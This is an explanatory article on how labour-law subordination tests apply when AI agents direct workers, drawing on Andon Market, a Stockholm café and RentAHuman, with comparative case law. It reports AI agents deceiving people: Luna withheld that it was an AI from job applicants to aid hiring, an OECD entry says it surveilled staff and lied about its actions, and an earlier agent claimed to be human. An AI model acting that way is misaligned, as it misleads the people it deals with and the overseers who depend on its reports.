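# Subordination tests and employer duties when AI agents direct human workers

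## Employment status and software that gives orders

Employment status is the legal classification of a person who works for pay: employee, self-employed or, in some countries, something in between. An employee works for a wage under the direction of an employer, the person or company that has the right to direct the work and owes the duties that come with that right. A self-employed person runs a business, however small, and sells its services to customers. Most civil-law countries (countries whose law is based on codes, such as France, Spain and Brazil) identify employees by subordination, the legal condition of working under another's power to give orders, check the work and punish breaches.

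Most of labour law's protection goes to employees. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, took this link between employee status and protection as the starting point for its *Employment Relationship Recommendation, 2006 (No. 198)*, a non-binding guide for governments. For about a decade, courts and legislatures have had to decide whether the link holds on digital labour platforms, the companies that organise paid work on request through apps and automated systems. AI agents now raise the question again. An AI agent here means an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as sending messages, paying and hiring. Lawyers also use "agent" in a different sense, for a person with authority to act for another.

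### What turns on status

Two couriers in Britain can carry the same meals through the same streets but have different rights because one is an employee and the other is self-employed. According to the British government's guidance, *Employment status and employment rights*, the employee has a right to the minimum wage, paid holidays, an itemised payslip and maternity leave. Once she earns enough, her employer must enrol her in a pension scheme and pay into it. After qualifying periods that vary by right, she also gains a minimum period of notice, redundancy pay and protection against unfair dismissal. The self-employed courier usually has only the rights in his contract, according to *Check your employment status*, a public guide from the charity Citizens Advice, although some safety and discrimination rules can still cover him. The minimum wage does not apply while he waits outside a restaurant,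 and he has to buy a new bicycle if his breaks. If the company closes his account, which is known as deactivation, he loses his income but has not legally been dismissed.

Just Eat, a food delivery company, has tried something close to both arrangements. GPA's *7,000 Just Eat couriers join employment tribunal to improve workers’ rights* (2026), which relays a report in The Guardian, describes the company's "Scoober" experiment, which offered couriers in six cities guaranteed minimum pay, sick pay and holiday pay. Just Eat scrapped it and dismissed around 1,700 couriers in 2023 as it went back to gig work. More than 7,000 couriers have since brought employment tribunal claims for rights including the minimum wage and holiday pay. The hearing opened on 5 May 2026, and a judgment is due later in the year.

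Social security and collective bargaining also depend on employment status. In *A window of opportunity at risk*, an analysis of German policy, Witzak (2026) observes that contractor status excludes many platform workers from both social security and collective representation. Competition law is a further obstacle to bargaining because it treats self-employed people as businesses, and businesses that fix their prices together risk breaking the ban on cartels. In its guidelines, the European Commission has taken the view that collective agreements on working conditions between platforms and self-employed people who work alone fall outside that ban. The preamble to *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), the European Union's law on platform work, cites those guidelines with approval.

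The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), the newest treaty on the subject, covers platform workers of every status, but article 10 guarantees a minimum wage only to those in an employment relationship. States that ratify the Convention need only consider a minimum wage for the rest. All platform workers get some protection, including safety measures and, on request, a written explanation of significant automated decisions that harm their access to work. Article 12 requires social security on terms no worse than those of other workers with the same status, so a self-employed courier gets whatever self-employed people in that country get, which may be very little. The Convention takes effect a year after two states have ratified it, so it cannot bind any state before June 2027.

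Some countries have a category between employee and contractor. In British law it is the "limb (b) worker", named after a paragraph of the Employment Rights Act 1996. This is someone who agrees to do the work personally, for a party that is not a client or customer of the worker's own business. Limb (b) workers get the minimum wage and paid holidays, but no redundancy pay and no general protection against unfair dismissal. The Just Eat couriers are asking for this status. Ius Laboris' *The Classification Conundrum* (2026), a survey by a network of law firms, describes newer versions elsewhere. Australia has an "employee-like worker", for whom a tribunal can set minimum standards on pay and conditions. Chile's independent platform worker remains a contractor but has a minimum wage and a maximum connection time. Malaysia put a single definition of "gig worker" in a 2025 statute. With such categories,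 a worker who fails to qualify as an employee loses less, but someone still has to decide which category each worker belongs in.

What happens in practice outweighs what the contract calls the relationship. This rule, known as the "primacy of facts", appears in the British guidance, the EU directive and the ILO Recommendation. The European Union considers it particularly relevant to platforms because one side often writes the terms alone. A company that passes its employees off as self-employed avoids the costs of employment and can undercut competitors who classify their workers correctly, which gives it a reason to mislabel them.

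### The bargain behind the protection

Protection is usually said to follow subordination because the two form an exchange. Leclerc (2014), in *Which securities for workers in times of crisis*, calls it commonplace to say that the employment contract offers workers stronger protection in return for accepting the employer's orders.

The exchange gives the employer flexibility. A restaurant that hires a cook does not have to list every dish in the contract; it can decide on the day. Labour lawyers call this right to decide the managerial prerogative. Davidov (2025), in *A Theory of the Contract of Employment*, describes it as "almost carte blanche" over how the other party performs the contract. He considers this extremely peculiar among contracts and notes that courts read the right into the agreement even where the contract does not mention it. In return, the employer takes on duties and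 the business risk, so it owes the cook's wage whether or not the tables fill up. For this reason, the ILO lists the absence of financial risk for the worker as a possible sign of employment.

Davidov gives three reasons why ordinary contract law cannot police such a deal. The worker's consent is questionable, since most applicants face a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The worker also submits to the employer's authority, and depends on the job for income, social standing and a sense of purpose. Free-market economists reply that an employee who dislikes an order can quit, and that this threat restrains employers. Davidov accepts that employees have some real choice, but argues that they usually lose a lot by quitting and depend on the relationship much more than the employer does. Statutes therefore set minimum rights, so the parties may not agree on a wage below the minimum or on continuous work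 without leave. A few scholars want to abolish the managerial prerogative, but Davidov sides with the more common view that it is acceptable, perhaps even necessary, as long as regulation limits it.

This reasoning applies whether a person or software gives the order. A courier who must obey or lose the work is equally dependent whether the instructions come from a foreman or through a phone. However, software can make the orders harder to prove and can obscure who the worker is contracting with.

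### From supervisor to app to AI agent

Suppose a delivery company wants fewer late meals. A human supervisor would tell a courier to take the faster road, and warn him the third time he was late. The order is explicit, and the courier knows who gave it and can dispute it.

A platform can put the same policy into software. Late couriers drop in a ranking and see fewer offers, and the system closes their accounts if they fall below some threshold. Algorithmic management is the general term for using software to assign, price, monitor, rate or end people's work. The EU directive's preamble lists managers' functions that such systems increasingly replace, including allocating tasks, setting schedules, evaluating work and applying adverse treatment. A platform may hardly need explicit orders if its penalties work well enough, so the European Union recognises punitive measures and other pressure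 as forms of direction and control. Witzak also describes these systems as instruments of control rather than neutral technologies.

The courier, meanwhile, often cannot find out which data counted against him, and may have no human contact with whom to discuss it. De Stefano (2025) argues that algorithmic systems amplify managerial powers by building them into automated processes that are difficult to scrutinise or contest. So the move from supervisor to app can hide control without weakening it. One thing stays in place, though. People at the company chose the rule, and a closed account traces back to their choice. (To call a platform's rules "fixed" is a simplification, since software may adjust prices and rankings from data. The company still decides what the software may do to a courier.)

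A company can give an AI agent a goal and let it decide how to direct workers. The agent might message one courier at six in the evening to tell him to use the ring road, offer a second a bonus, and drop a third from the weekend rota for a reason that appears in no policy. Nobody at the company wrote those messages, and perhaps nobody read them. On RentAHuman, a marketplace, AI agents hire people for small physical errands. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a lawyer's commentary on the site, notes that an agent given only a general aim may tell a worker to do something illegal, even though its deployer neither drafted nor checked the order and could not have foreseen it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes the broader point that some existing regulatory frameworks assume a human user always stands between an AI system and its effects, which is no longer true with agents.

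How much this changes legally is less clear. Lee (2026), in *The Shadow Boss*, goes furthest. Lee argues that a platform's algorithm is a tool of the company behind it, which is the legal and economic principal, the party on whose behalf the work is done, whereas on RentAHuman the software itself is the client, with its own budget and goals. That may be a fair description of how the work is organised, although Lee constructs scenarios rather than observing workplaces. It would go too far as a statement of law because, as Lee notes, a person or organisation may configure and finance the agent, and AI systems have no legal personality. An agent therefore cannot be a party to the contract or owe anyone wages. Although no human decides on each particular order, there is still a deployer, the person or company that puts the agent to work and for whose purposes it acts.

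### Three separate questions

People often conflate three questions about work directed by software: whether the worker is subordinate, to whom, and who is responsible when someone breaches the employer's duties. A clear answer to one can leave the others unresolved.

A courier may clearly work under orders while the subcontractor that signed his contract and the company that owns the app each say the other is his employer. The European Union acknowledges that platform work often involves subcontracting chains and blurred responsibilities, so the preamble to its directive calls for clear identification of the party or parties who must carry out the employer's obligations once the facts establish an employment relationship. Two or more persons can be joint employers, each owing some or all of the duties to the same worker.

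AI agents add a practical difficulty because the worker may not know what kind of party is hiring. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), a study of job posts on RentAHuman, found that the site's data listed the hirer as "human" in 300 of 303 posts, including every post submitted through the site's software interfaces. A worker claiming unpaid wages needs to name the party responsible. JURIST lists three possibilities: the developer that built the agent, the company that owns the account, and the marketplace.

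Liability can extend to parties that do not owe workers an employer's duties. If faulty software leads an agent to underpay a team of couriers, their employer owes them the missing wages, but it may try to recover the money from the developer. Witzak proposes that labour-law duties should attach to whoever effectively organises and governs the work. This is attractive for subcontracting, where someone usually controls the work even if the contracts hide who. It is less clear how the proposal applies to AI agents, because the deployer sets the goal while the developer shapes how the model pursues it.

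JURIST regards the unforeseen instruction as a new kind of accountability problem because no earlier tool routinely generated instructions its operator could not foresee. That is probably right about tools, but it is less clearly right about management, since employers have never foreseen every order their human supervisors give, and the law often holds them responsible for those orders anyway. Much depends on whether courts compare an AI agent to a machine or to a human supervisor.

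### Existing staff and engaged contractors

How many of the three questions are really in dispute depends on how the person came to work under the agent.

When a firm puts an AI agent in charge of its existing employees, their status is clear because they have contracts of employment and know who their employer is. The dispute is over how much of its authority the employer may delegate to the agent, and on what conditions. *Delegating an Employer’s Managerial Prerogative to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines the most basic question, whether only natural persons can lawfully exercise that authority. The EU directive regulates platforms, so it does not help most of these employees. The European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), a resolution with recommendations to the Commission, addresses workplaces in general.

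When an AI agent engages people as contractors, task by task, their employment status is in dispute, and the identity of their employer may be too. At Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by an AI agent, the agent used gig workers to build the store and full-time employees to run it, according to blooloop's *Andon Market*. Andon Labs, the start-up behind the experiment, formally employs the shop staff, as Lichtenberg (2026) also reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. By contrast, the agent found the painters online, gave them instructions by phone and paid them when the job was finished.

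Working for an AI client does not by itself make someone an employee. A painter who has other customers, supplies the brushes and sets the price looks like an independent business, even if an AI agent placed the order. Someone who runs errands for the same agent every day, at prices it sets and under threat of losing access to the work, would have a much stronger case for employee status.

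## What AI agents have done as managers

Andon Market, which has employees, and RentAHuman, which is used for one-off errands, both opened in 2026 and are working examples of these two arrangements. Most information about each comes from the company behind it. Both companies benefit from publicity, so their accounts call for some caution.

### The shop and its manager

Andon Labs tests how AI agents behave when they run real businesses. In an earlier experiment with the AI company Anthropic, an agent ran a shop in Anthropic's lunchroom, lost money and once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Andon Market, a later experiment, was a bigger step because it needed staff. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the lab signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop and gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. It told Luna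 to open a store and make a profit.

Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It works through email, a phone line, the card and the shop's security cameras. According to Particle.news' *AI Bot Luna Runs a San Francisco Store in Live Retail Experiment*, the employees unpack deliveries, stock shelves and get their directions through Slack, a workplace messaging service. Customers use an old-fashioned telephone to tell Luna what they are buying, and Luna totals the purchase on a nearby iPad.

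The model that runs Luna has changed. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, according to The Next Web's account of the dismissal. A photograph published in December with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows the name of a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, on the shop's screen. For the staff, this is a little like getting a new supervisor with the old one's name, while their employer stays the same.

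Andon Labs provided the lease and the money for Andon Market. An archived version of the shop's website calls it "AI-owned" and has Luna claim to own it, but that is marketing. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market blog post in Luna's voice, more accurately credits the lab with providing the lease and the employees.

### Hiring by phone

Luna advertised on the job site Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. It offered some of them work after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they lacked retail experience.

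Accounts differ on how many people Luna hired. Fortune (2026) reports two full-time workers. Pirate Wires, an online publication, interviewed a part-time employee who had worked for Luna since the opening on 1 April and was one of three people it had hired. The accounts may count part-timers differently. The staff are employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection.

Luna did not always tell applicants that they were talking to an AI unless they asked directly. It said that being AI-operated was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", since it would confuse candidates and put off good ones. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of the lab's own launch post, also describes Luna as staying silent when it judged that disclosure would hurt its chances of hiring. A language model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence of what caused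 its behaviour, but here the stated reason fits the conduct. Some applicants may have accepted an offer without knowing that an AI would supervise them.

Luna was less careful with contractors. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan for the storefront, apparently after making a mistake in a location menu on Yelp, a business directory.

### Day-to-day supervision

The OECD incident database entry *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) records that Luna, an AI store manager, surveilled employees and lied about what it had done in the store. Shop cameras can guard against shoplifting or monitor staff, and the entry treats Luna's conduct as monitoring staff. The database's summaries are AI-generated and do not represent the OECD's official views, so a court would want the camera logs and Luna's messages before relying on either finding.

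The scheduling errors are easier to establish. The day after the opening, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. Moneywise describes the same episode as a failure to schedule anyone for the shop's second day. It also reports that Luna later arranged for a technician and a member of Andon Labs' staff to be at the shop early on a Sunday, although the staff member was not due to work. These were a manager's mistakes, because the lab had left the agent to decide who would work and when.

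The evidence on how closely Luna supervises people is mixed. The employee who spoke to Pirate Wires called it "the easiest job I've ever had" and described his supervisor as "a damn near non-entity". But in June, when John Torous and Jill Noorily, of the Division of Digital Psychiatry at the Beth Israel Deaconess hospital, tried to buy two mugs while Luna was offline, the employee on duty could not accept cash, a card or an online payment because nobody had authorised it. The visitors spent about two weeks emailing Luna, which sent payment links that failed and contradictory instructions, and the mugs eventually arrived broken.

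So an employee may hear little from Luna and still have almost no authority of his own. At Andon Market the sale had to go through the agent, whereas a shop assistant whose human manager was away would probably take the money and explain later.

### The August dismissal

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that an employee had lost their job after arriving late for 17 of 23 shifts. Perrigo (2026) reported the story for TIME in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*. The title attributes the firing to the AI model, but the sequence of events was more complicated.

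Luna had written the attendance policy months earlier but then lost track of it. Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026), a note by a human-resources consultancy, repeats TIME's explanation that the employee handbook had "disappeared" from the model's working memory. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so older material doesn't affect its decisions unless the system stores it and the model looks it up. Luna issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training, but for months it took no action under the employment contract.

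The lab's staff eventually stepped in and asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and then assess whether the employee was still a good fit. According to The Next Web, Luna then recommended ending the person's employment, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that Luna first recommended a formal warning. A member of the lab's staff told it that warnings had already been issued, and it agreed to dismissal only after further prompting. Luna had issued those warnings itself, but they had presumably dropped out of its memory along with the handbook.

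In the shorter account, an agent applied its policy after someone reminded it that the policy existed. In the fuller account, a human kept asking until the agent recommended dismissal. The fuller account seems more useful because it explains how the recommendation changed, and nothing in the shorter one contradicts it. The agent contributed the rule, some of the warnings and a recommendation. Humans raised the case, supplied missing facts, and approved and implemented the outcome. The company they work for was the formal employer.

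The dismissal is a poor test of whether a human would stop an agent that had gone wrong, because the people who reviewed the recommendation belonged to the same small company that had prompted it. Andon Labs had promised at the launch that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", and added "For now." The dismissal technically kept that promise. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the lab, said that it would have intervened over an illegal or unethical decision but did not regard this as one, because the policy had been clearly stated. The Next Web doubts that an ordinary employer would keep such a structure in place. An ordinary employer would have less reason to, since it would be using the agent to save managers' time.

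The firing was new in that a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, took part in the decision. The OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026) is too broad in calling it the first known case of an AI manager terminating staff. Delivery platforms' algorithms had already removed workers, as InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект вперше звільнив людину* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of TIME's story, points out. The lateness case also did not cause the store's financial losses, although the full OECD headline links them to the firing. InternetUA puts the losses at almost $40,000 over five months and attributes them to doubtful business decisions.

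Petersson thought Luna had been too soft and said a human boss "would probably fire them much sooner". But he warned, according to InternetUA, that developers increasingly train models to be more ruthless and to pursue goals, and that people may not want to live in a future where such models can fire them. The article also quotes one of the shop's workers, who found the arrangement sickening but stayed because he needed the job.

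The agent's leniency also harmed the employee. Someone who gets months of warnings without consequences may reasonably conclude that the rule is not in force, and then lose the job when a human reminds the agent of the rule. A tribunal would want to know who told the employee what at each stage. It would have an unusually good record, because the agent's conversations with the lab are in writing.

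### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs repeated the experiment in Sweden with a different agent, Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. lukaspetersson's *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm* reports that the lab signed a lease at Norrbackagatan 48 and gave the space to Mona. Business Today (2026) reports that the experiment started on 18 April and that Mona set the menu prices, managed the accounts and applied for food permits.

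Mona did at least as much of the hiring as Luna did. Fortune reports that when the café needed a barista, Mona posted the listings, screened the résumés, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers without human help. A news agency photo caption in Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) describes an AI chatbot running the café "with a human barista following orders".

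The staff could not carry out all of Mona's ideas. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the lab's account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove. When the staff said they could not cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas eventually displayed Mona's stranger purchases to customers on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame", which suggests that they did not fear Mona as a manager.

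The café struggled commercially. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reported sales of more than $5,700 since the opening, with less than $5,000 of the original budget left. There is little evidence about working conditions. The OECD's *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026) mentions risks to labour rights and employees' well-being, but it is inconsistent about whether any harm occurred. Its summary finds no direct harm so far, while the explanation below it refers to violations of labour rights. The entry doesn't describe a violation, so it is better evidence of concern than of a breach.

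Swedish law governs the baristas' employment, even though the lab is based in San Francisco and an American company built the model. Under the Rome I Regulation, the EU's rules on which country's law applies to a contract, an employer and employee may choose another country's law, but the choice cannot remove the mandatory protections of the law that would otherwise apply. That is normally the law of the place where the employee habitually works. The café's staff work in Stockholm, so Swedish employment law and the EU rules that bind Sweden protect them. Neither applies to the staff of Andon Market, who work in California.

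### How an agent hires through RentAHuman

The software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman in early February 2026. Workers list their location, skills and hourly rate on the site, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*.

According to the company's instructions for developers, reproduced in Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp*, an agent connects through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking AI models to outside tools. The agent can open an account without human involvement by supplying a name and an email address, and it immediately receives a key that lets it use the site. Alternatively, it can generate a short code that a human operator enters to link the agent to themselves.

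Each installation also gets a cryptographic identity that the company says is impossible to impersonate. This helps a worker check that today's messages come from the same account as yesterday's. It does not reveal who deployed the agent, and one installation can create several identities, switch between them and delete them. A worker with a complaint would find the payment more useful for tracing the deployer, because on a standard account someone has to pay through a checkout page run by Stripe, a payments company.

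An agent finds people by searching by skill, price or name and reading their reviews. It can agree terms with someone by message, book a service that a person already offers, or post a task, which the site calls a bounty, and choose among the applicants. A single bounty can take up to 500 people. One of the company's examples is a request for ten people to hold promotional signs in Times Square for two hours at $75, with bright clothing preferred. The hirer sets the budget for a bounty, but workers can advertise their own rates and choose which bounties to apply for.

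The agent gives its instructions in the task description and, for a commission aimed at a particular person, in a separate list of completion criteria. These can be exact: another of the company's examples offers $200 for ten product photographs, each at least 3,000 pixels square, on a white background and in a specified file format, by a fixed deadline. The criteria describe the result, but the photographer decides when to start and which camera to use. A worker who must hold a sign for two hours at a set place has much less choice.

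On its home page, *Hire humans for any task*, RentAHuman asks hirers to specify what proof they need and to check that the worker completed the task "exactly as requested". For some tasks, the worker uploads photos, videos or documents. The hirer then approves the work and releases the money.

Until then the money sits in escrow, where neither side can withdraw it alone. API Evangelist's directory entry *Rentahuman* says the hirer can fund the escrow by card through Stripe or with USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. If the hirer does nothing after the work is due, the site pays the worker automatically, two days after the deadline in the photography example. A dissatisfied hirer can open a dispute, which freezes the money until an administrator reviews the case. The marketplace therefore decides contested payments, at least within its own system.

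Unlike other customers, enterprise customers pay after they confirm that the job is complete, rather than in advance. Their workers therefore finish the job before any money is set aside and bear the risk of nonpayment that the escrow was supposed to remove.

Agents have commands for rejecting an applicant, cancelling a task and disputing a payment, but none for suspending a worker's account. An agent can refuse to hire someone again, but only the site could deactivate the account. The company limits agents to one-off tasks and reserves the site's continuing data-collection programmes for a partner. This makes long relationships less likely, although an agent could still hire the same person every day.

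### Sign-ups and paid work

Liteplo says on the start-up investor Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page that the site reached 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks. JURIST reported more than 776,000 sign-ups in July, and RentAHuman's home page listed over 787,000 profiles by early December. If the two later figures measure roughly the same thing, growth almost stopped after the first months.

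Figures for completed work are harder to find, but the available evidence suggests there is very little of it per person. Even if all of the early revenue had gone to workers, it would have come to four cents per user a month. Revenue is also a poor measure of wages, since it is what the company takes in. In *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (Ars Technica, 2026), a reporter tried to find work on the site shortly after its launch and earned nothing, though one person's experience over two days is weak evidence about the following months. The study of job posts described earlier may have covered only part of the market, but the 303 posts it analysed are very few compared with the hundreds of thousands of people looking for work.

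iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026) reported in October that the tasks are usually brief. JURIST's examples include checking that a shop's address exists and watering a tree that looks dry. Some people cannot take them. The site told a JURIST writer who tried to register from Iran that bounties were not available in his country. Workers elsewhere may struggle to collect their pay without a bank account that can receive international transfers.

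RentAHuman may also do more than run the marketplace. The company describes "live deployments" that include data collection for AI and robotics companies and an AI-managed laundromat, which it uses to learn how agents hire workers and recover from operational failures. A person who does errands for that laundromat could be dealing with RentAHuman both as a participant in the business and as the site that found the job and holds the money.

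## How courts test for subordination

Unlike the staff of Andon Market, someone who runs errands for RentAHuman's laundromat has no employment contract, only a task description and a payment. If she claimed the minimum wage, a court would have to work out her status from what happened in practice. Judges gather facts about the work and apply a legal test to them. These tests differ in which facts count, whether a strong fact can make up for a missing one, and who loses when the evidence is unclear.

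An invented case illustrates the differences. Rosa repairs bicycles for a rental company. She works at its depot alongside mechanics it employs, but she picks her own days and nobody tells her how to fix a brake. She brings her own tools, and the company sets the price it pays her for each repair. Two thirds of her income comes from her own small repair shop. Software at the depot records how long each repair takes and how many bicycles come back faulty, and mechanics with poor figures get fewer bicycles the following week. Her contract describes her as an independent contractor.

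### Facts before labels

That last fact matters least under the principle of the primacy of facts. Under ILO Recommendation 198, how someone works and how she gets paid matter most. Jeammaud (2020) traces the French version of the rule to a "great ruling" of 2000, *Labbane*, which also established that the parties cannot contract out of employee status. Waas (2019) explains in *The legal definition of the employment contract in section 611a* that German courts apply the same rule because an employer could otherwise avoid mandatory protection by wording the contract differently. But German judges look for a settled practice, so one unusual week at the depot would not make Rosa an employee.

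The Recommendation also lists fourteen signs of employment, which lawyers call indicia, that governments might write into their laws. Some concern whether the worker follows instructions, forms part of the organisation, must do the job personally, and keeps set hours or has to be available, and whether the other side supplies the tools. Others concern money, such as regular pay, holidays, travel expenses and whether the job is the worker's main source of income. Rosa's case has some of these signs and lacks others. The ILO does not set how many are enough. It leaves countries to choose the condition that the signs should prove, and offers "subordination or dependence" as examples. It adds that policy should not interfere with genuine commercial relationships.

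### Three powers in France

French courts have used the same test for subordination since 1996, when the Cour de cassation, the country's highest court for private disputes, decided a case about the bank Société Générale. A worker is subordinate if they work under the authority of an employer who has the power to give orders, check that the worker carries them out and punish breaches. According to de Senga (2001), the ruling gave labour law and social security law a single definition of an employee. A worker who passes the test is therefore protected by both.

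The formula refers to powers, so an employer who seldom gives orders may still hold those powers. Judges infer them from ordinary facts. In a case reported by the French human-resources site LégiSocial, a man worked in a team, used the company's offices and email address, had to send a report by noon every Friday, and needed approval for most initiatives. The court found subordination without requiring a written disciplinary code.

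Working within a service that someone else has organised can indicate subordination but does not prove it, and it counts only where the employer sets the working conditions unilaterally. The Cour de cassation's *Note explicative relative à l'arrêt n°374 du 4 mars 2020* (2020), which explains its first ruling on Uber, also lists signs of self-employment, namely the freedom to build up one's own customers, set prices and decide how to perform the service. French law presumes that people on the business registers are self-employed, but a worker can rebut this by proving permanent legal subordination. France has no third category between employee and self-employed, so a worker who fails to prove subordination gets none of an employee's rights under this test.

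Rosa has her own customers at her shop but none at the depot, where the company sets the price and checks her work through its software. The hard question is whether giving her fewer bicycles next week is a sanction. The company would say that any business may buy less from a weak supplier. Uber made a similar argument in the Cour de cassation's *Arrêt n°374 du 4 mars 2020 (19-13.316)* (2020), saying that closing an account is not discipline because any party to a commercial contract can end it when the other side breaks its terms. The court rejected this argument on the facts of that case. Rosa's case for subordination is weaker on orders, because nobody prescribes how she works.

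### Spain and Italy

Spain's Workers' Statute covers people who work for pay and meet two tests. They must work within another person's organisation and under that person's direction, which lawyers call dependence, and they must work for another's account (*ajenidad*), which concerns who owns the result and who bears the risk. For example, a baker works for the bakery's account if the bread belongs to the bakery as it leaves the oven, and for her own if the bread is hers to sell.

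Alonso Jaramillo and Sánchez (2026), in *La redefinición del haz de indicios de laboralidad*, list the points the Spanish Supreme Court considered when it applied the pair to a delivery rider in 2020, including who collected the customers' money and how the rider's investment compared with the company's. On those points Rosa looks more like an employee, even though she owns her tools. The company owns the fleet and keeps the rental income, and her spanners cost very little by comparison. Dependence would be harder for her to show, although the court accepted that free choice of hours does not rule out employment.

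Italian law distinguishes between directing a worker and organising their work. Under article 2094 of the Civil Code, an employee works under the employer's direction. A 2015 decree extended the rules of employment to people who do continuous and mainly personal work for a client who organises how they perform it. Italian lawyers call the two situations hetero-direction and hetero-organisation, "hetero" meaning "by another". Ordering Rosa to replace the brake cable before the chain would be direction, while deciding where she works and how many bicycles reach her bench would be organisation.

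An Italian court could therefore give Rosa most of an employee's protection without finding that anyone commands her. It would still have to distinguish organisation by the client from coordination, where both sides agree on the arrangements and the worker otherwise runs her own activity. If Rosa and the company had negotiated the depot arrangements as equals, she would probably be a coordinated contractor, a long-standing category in Italy with fewer rights.

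### Weighing everything in Germany and the Netherlands

Germany had no statutory definition of an employee until 2017, when parliament added section 611a to the Civil Code. The German text on gesetze.legal, *§ 611a BGB*, requires work that is subject to instructions, determined by others and personally dependent. The employer's instructions may concern the content, manner, time or place of the work. A person counts as working under instructions if she is not essentially free to organise her activity and choose her hours. The required degree of dependence varies with the kind of work, and the court must assess all the circumstances together.

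Waas shows that this mostly codifies what the Federal Labour Court already did. That court treats "employee" as a type, identified by overall resemblance, and has held that no single feature is indispensable. The presence or absence of instructions proves little by itself, since a customer may also instruct a builder and skilled specialists need few instructions. Someone who delivers newspapers may get almost no instructions from the publisher, but the fixed district, list of addresses and deadline leave them little to decide. Radio broadcasters who work to a duty schedule are likely to be employees even if they can turn down some assignments.

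In the German textbook *Arbeitsrecht*, Klocke reduces the definition to a private-law contract, services for pay and personal dependence, and warns against applying it mechanically. Rosa satisfies the first two. On personal dependence, her free choice of days counts heavily against her. The presence of employed mechanics at the next bench helps her, since German judges sometimes ask whether people who are clearly employees do similar work. She would probably lose, but a judge who gave more weight to the depot could rule in her favor without misreading the statute.

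The Dutch Civil Code requires an employment contract to involve labour, pay and work under another's direction and control, in the translation used by COMPTRASEC's *International Legal News The Netherlands* (2024). All three must be present. Loyens & Loeff's *Deliveroo applied in case law of the lower courts* (2024), a law firm's survey, explains that heavy control cannot make up for a lack of pay. The court first establishes what rights and duties the parties agreed, taking their intentions into account. It then decides whether those rights and duties amount to employment, regardless of what status the parties wanted.

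For this second step the Dutch Supreme Court gave a list in its Deliveroo judgment of 24 March 2023. The Hoge Raad's *ECLI:NL:HR:2025:319* (2025), a later ruling by the same court, repeats it with numbers:

1. the nature and duration of the work;
2. how the parties determine the work and the hours;
3. how far the work and the worker form part of the organisation;
4. whether the worker must do the work personally;
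5. how the contract came about;
6. how the parties set the pay and how the worker receives it;
7. the amount of pay;
8. whether the worker bears commercial risk;
9. whether she acts, or can act, as an entrepreneur, for example by building a reputation, finding clients and working for several of them.

The list is not exhaustive, and a contract term's weight depends partly on whether it has any practical meaning for the worker. According to Loyens & Loeff, a right to send a substitute suggests self-employment if the worker can replace herself permanently, send several people at once and make a business of it. The right carries little weight if the company picks the substitute or the pay is too low to hire one. On the third point, the survey considers the work and the worker separately. Window cleaning, for example, is not part of a law firm's normal business. A person can also do a firm's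 core work but remain outside its organisation, perhaps because she has no company email address and no leave scheme.

In 2025 the Hoge Raad refused to rank the nine points. It also held that the ninth covers a worker's business activity outside the relationship, and accepted that two people doing identical work for the same company could therefore have different statuses. Rosa's shop would count against her being an employee, while a mechanic working beside her with the same contract and software but no shop might be one. The Amsterdam appeal court, which had referred the questions, considered this outcome very undesirable.

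### The European Union's definition

In *Lawrie-Blum* (1986), the European Court of Justice defined a worker as someone who, for a certain period, performs services for and under the direction of another person in return for pay. The case was about a British trainee teacher in Germany and concerned free movement between member states, but the court has since used the definition for other EU rights, including health and safety rules and limits on working time.

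For those rights, EU law sets the definition, so a member state cannot exclude people by calling them self-employed. The Cour de cassation cites EU rulings that disregard self-employed status when the independence is fictitious, and one holding that the lack of any duty to accept an assignment made no difference in the context of that case. Qualifying under the EU definition brings fewer rights than qualifying under a national test. If Rosa qualified, she would get paid leave and rest periods under the EU's working-time rules, but her protection against dismissal would still depend mainly on national law. In practice, the two definitions overlap a good deal. Wolters Kluwer's *Implementing the Presumption of Employment of the Platform Work Directive* notes that every member state already uses direction and control to identify employment.

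### Britain and California

English judges still start from *Ready Mixed Concrete* (1968), in which the High Court set three conditions for a contract of employment. The worker must provide her own work and skill for pay, she must accept a sufficient degree of control, and the other terms must be consistent with employment. The driver in that case wore the company's uniform and had to obey its reasonable orders, but the judge found that he ran his own business because he owned the lorry, paid its running costs and could hire another driver.

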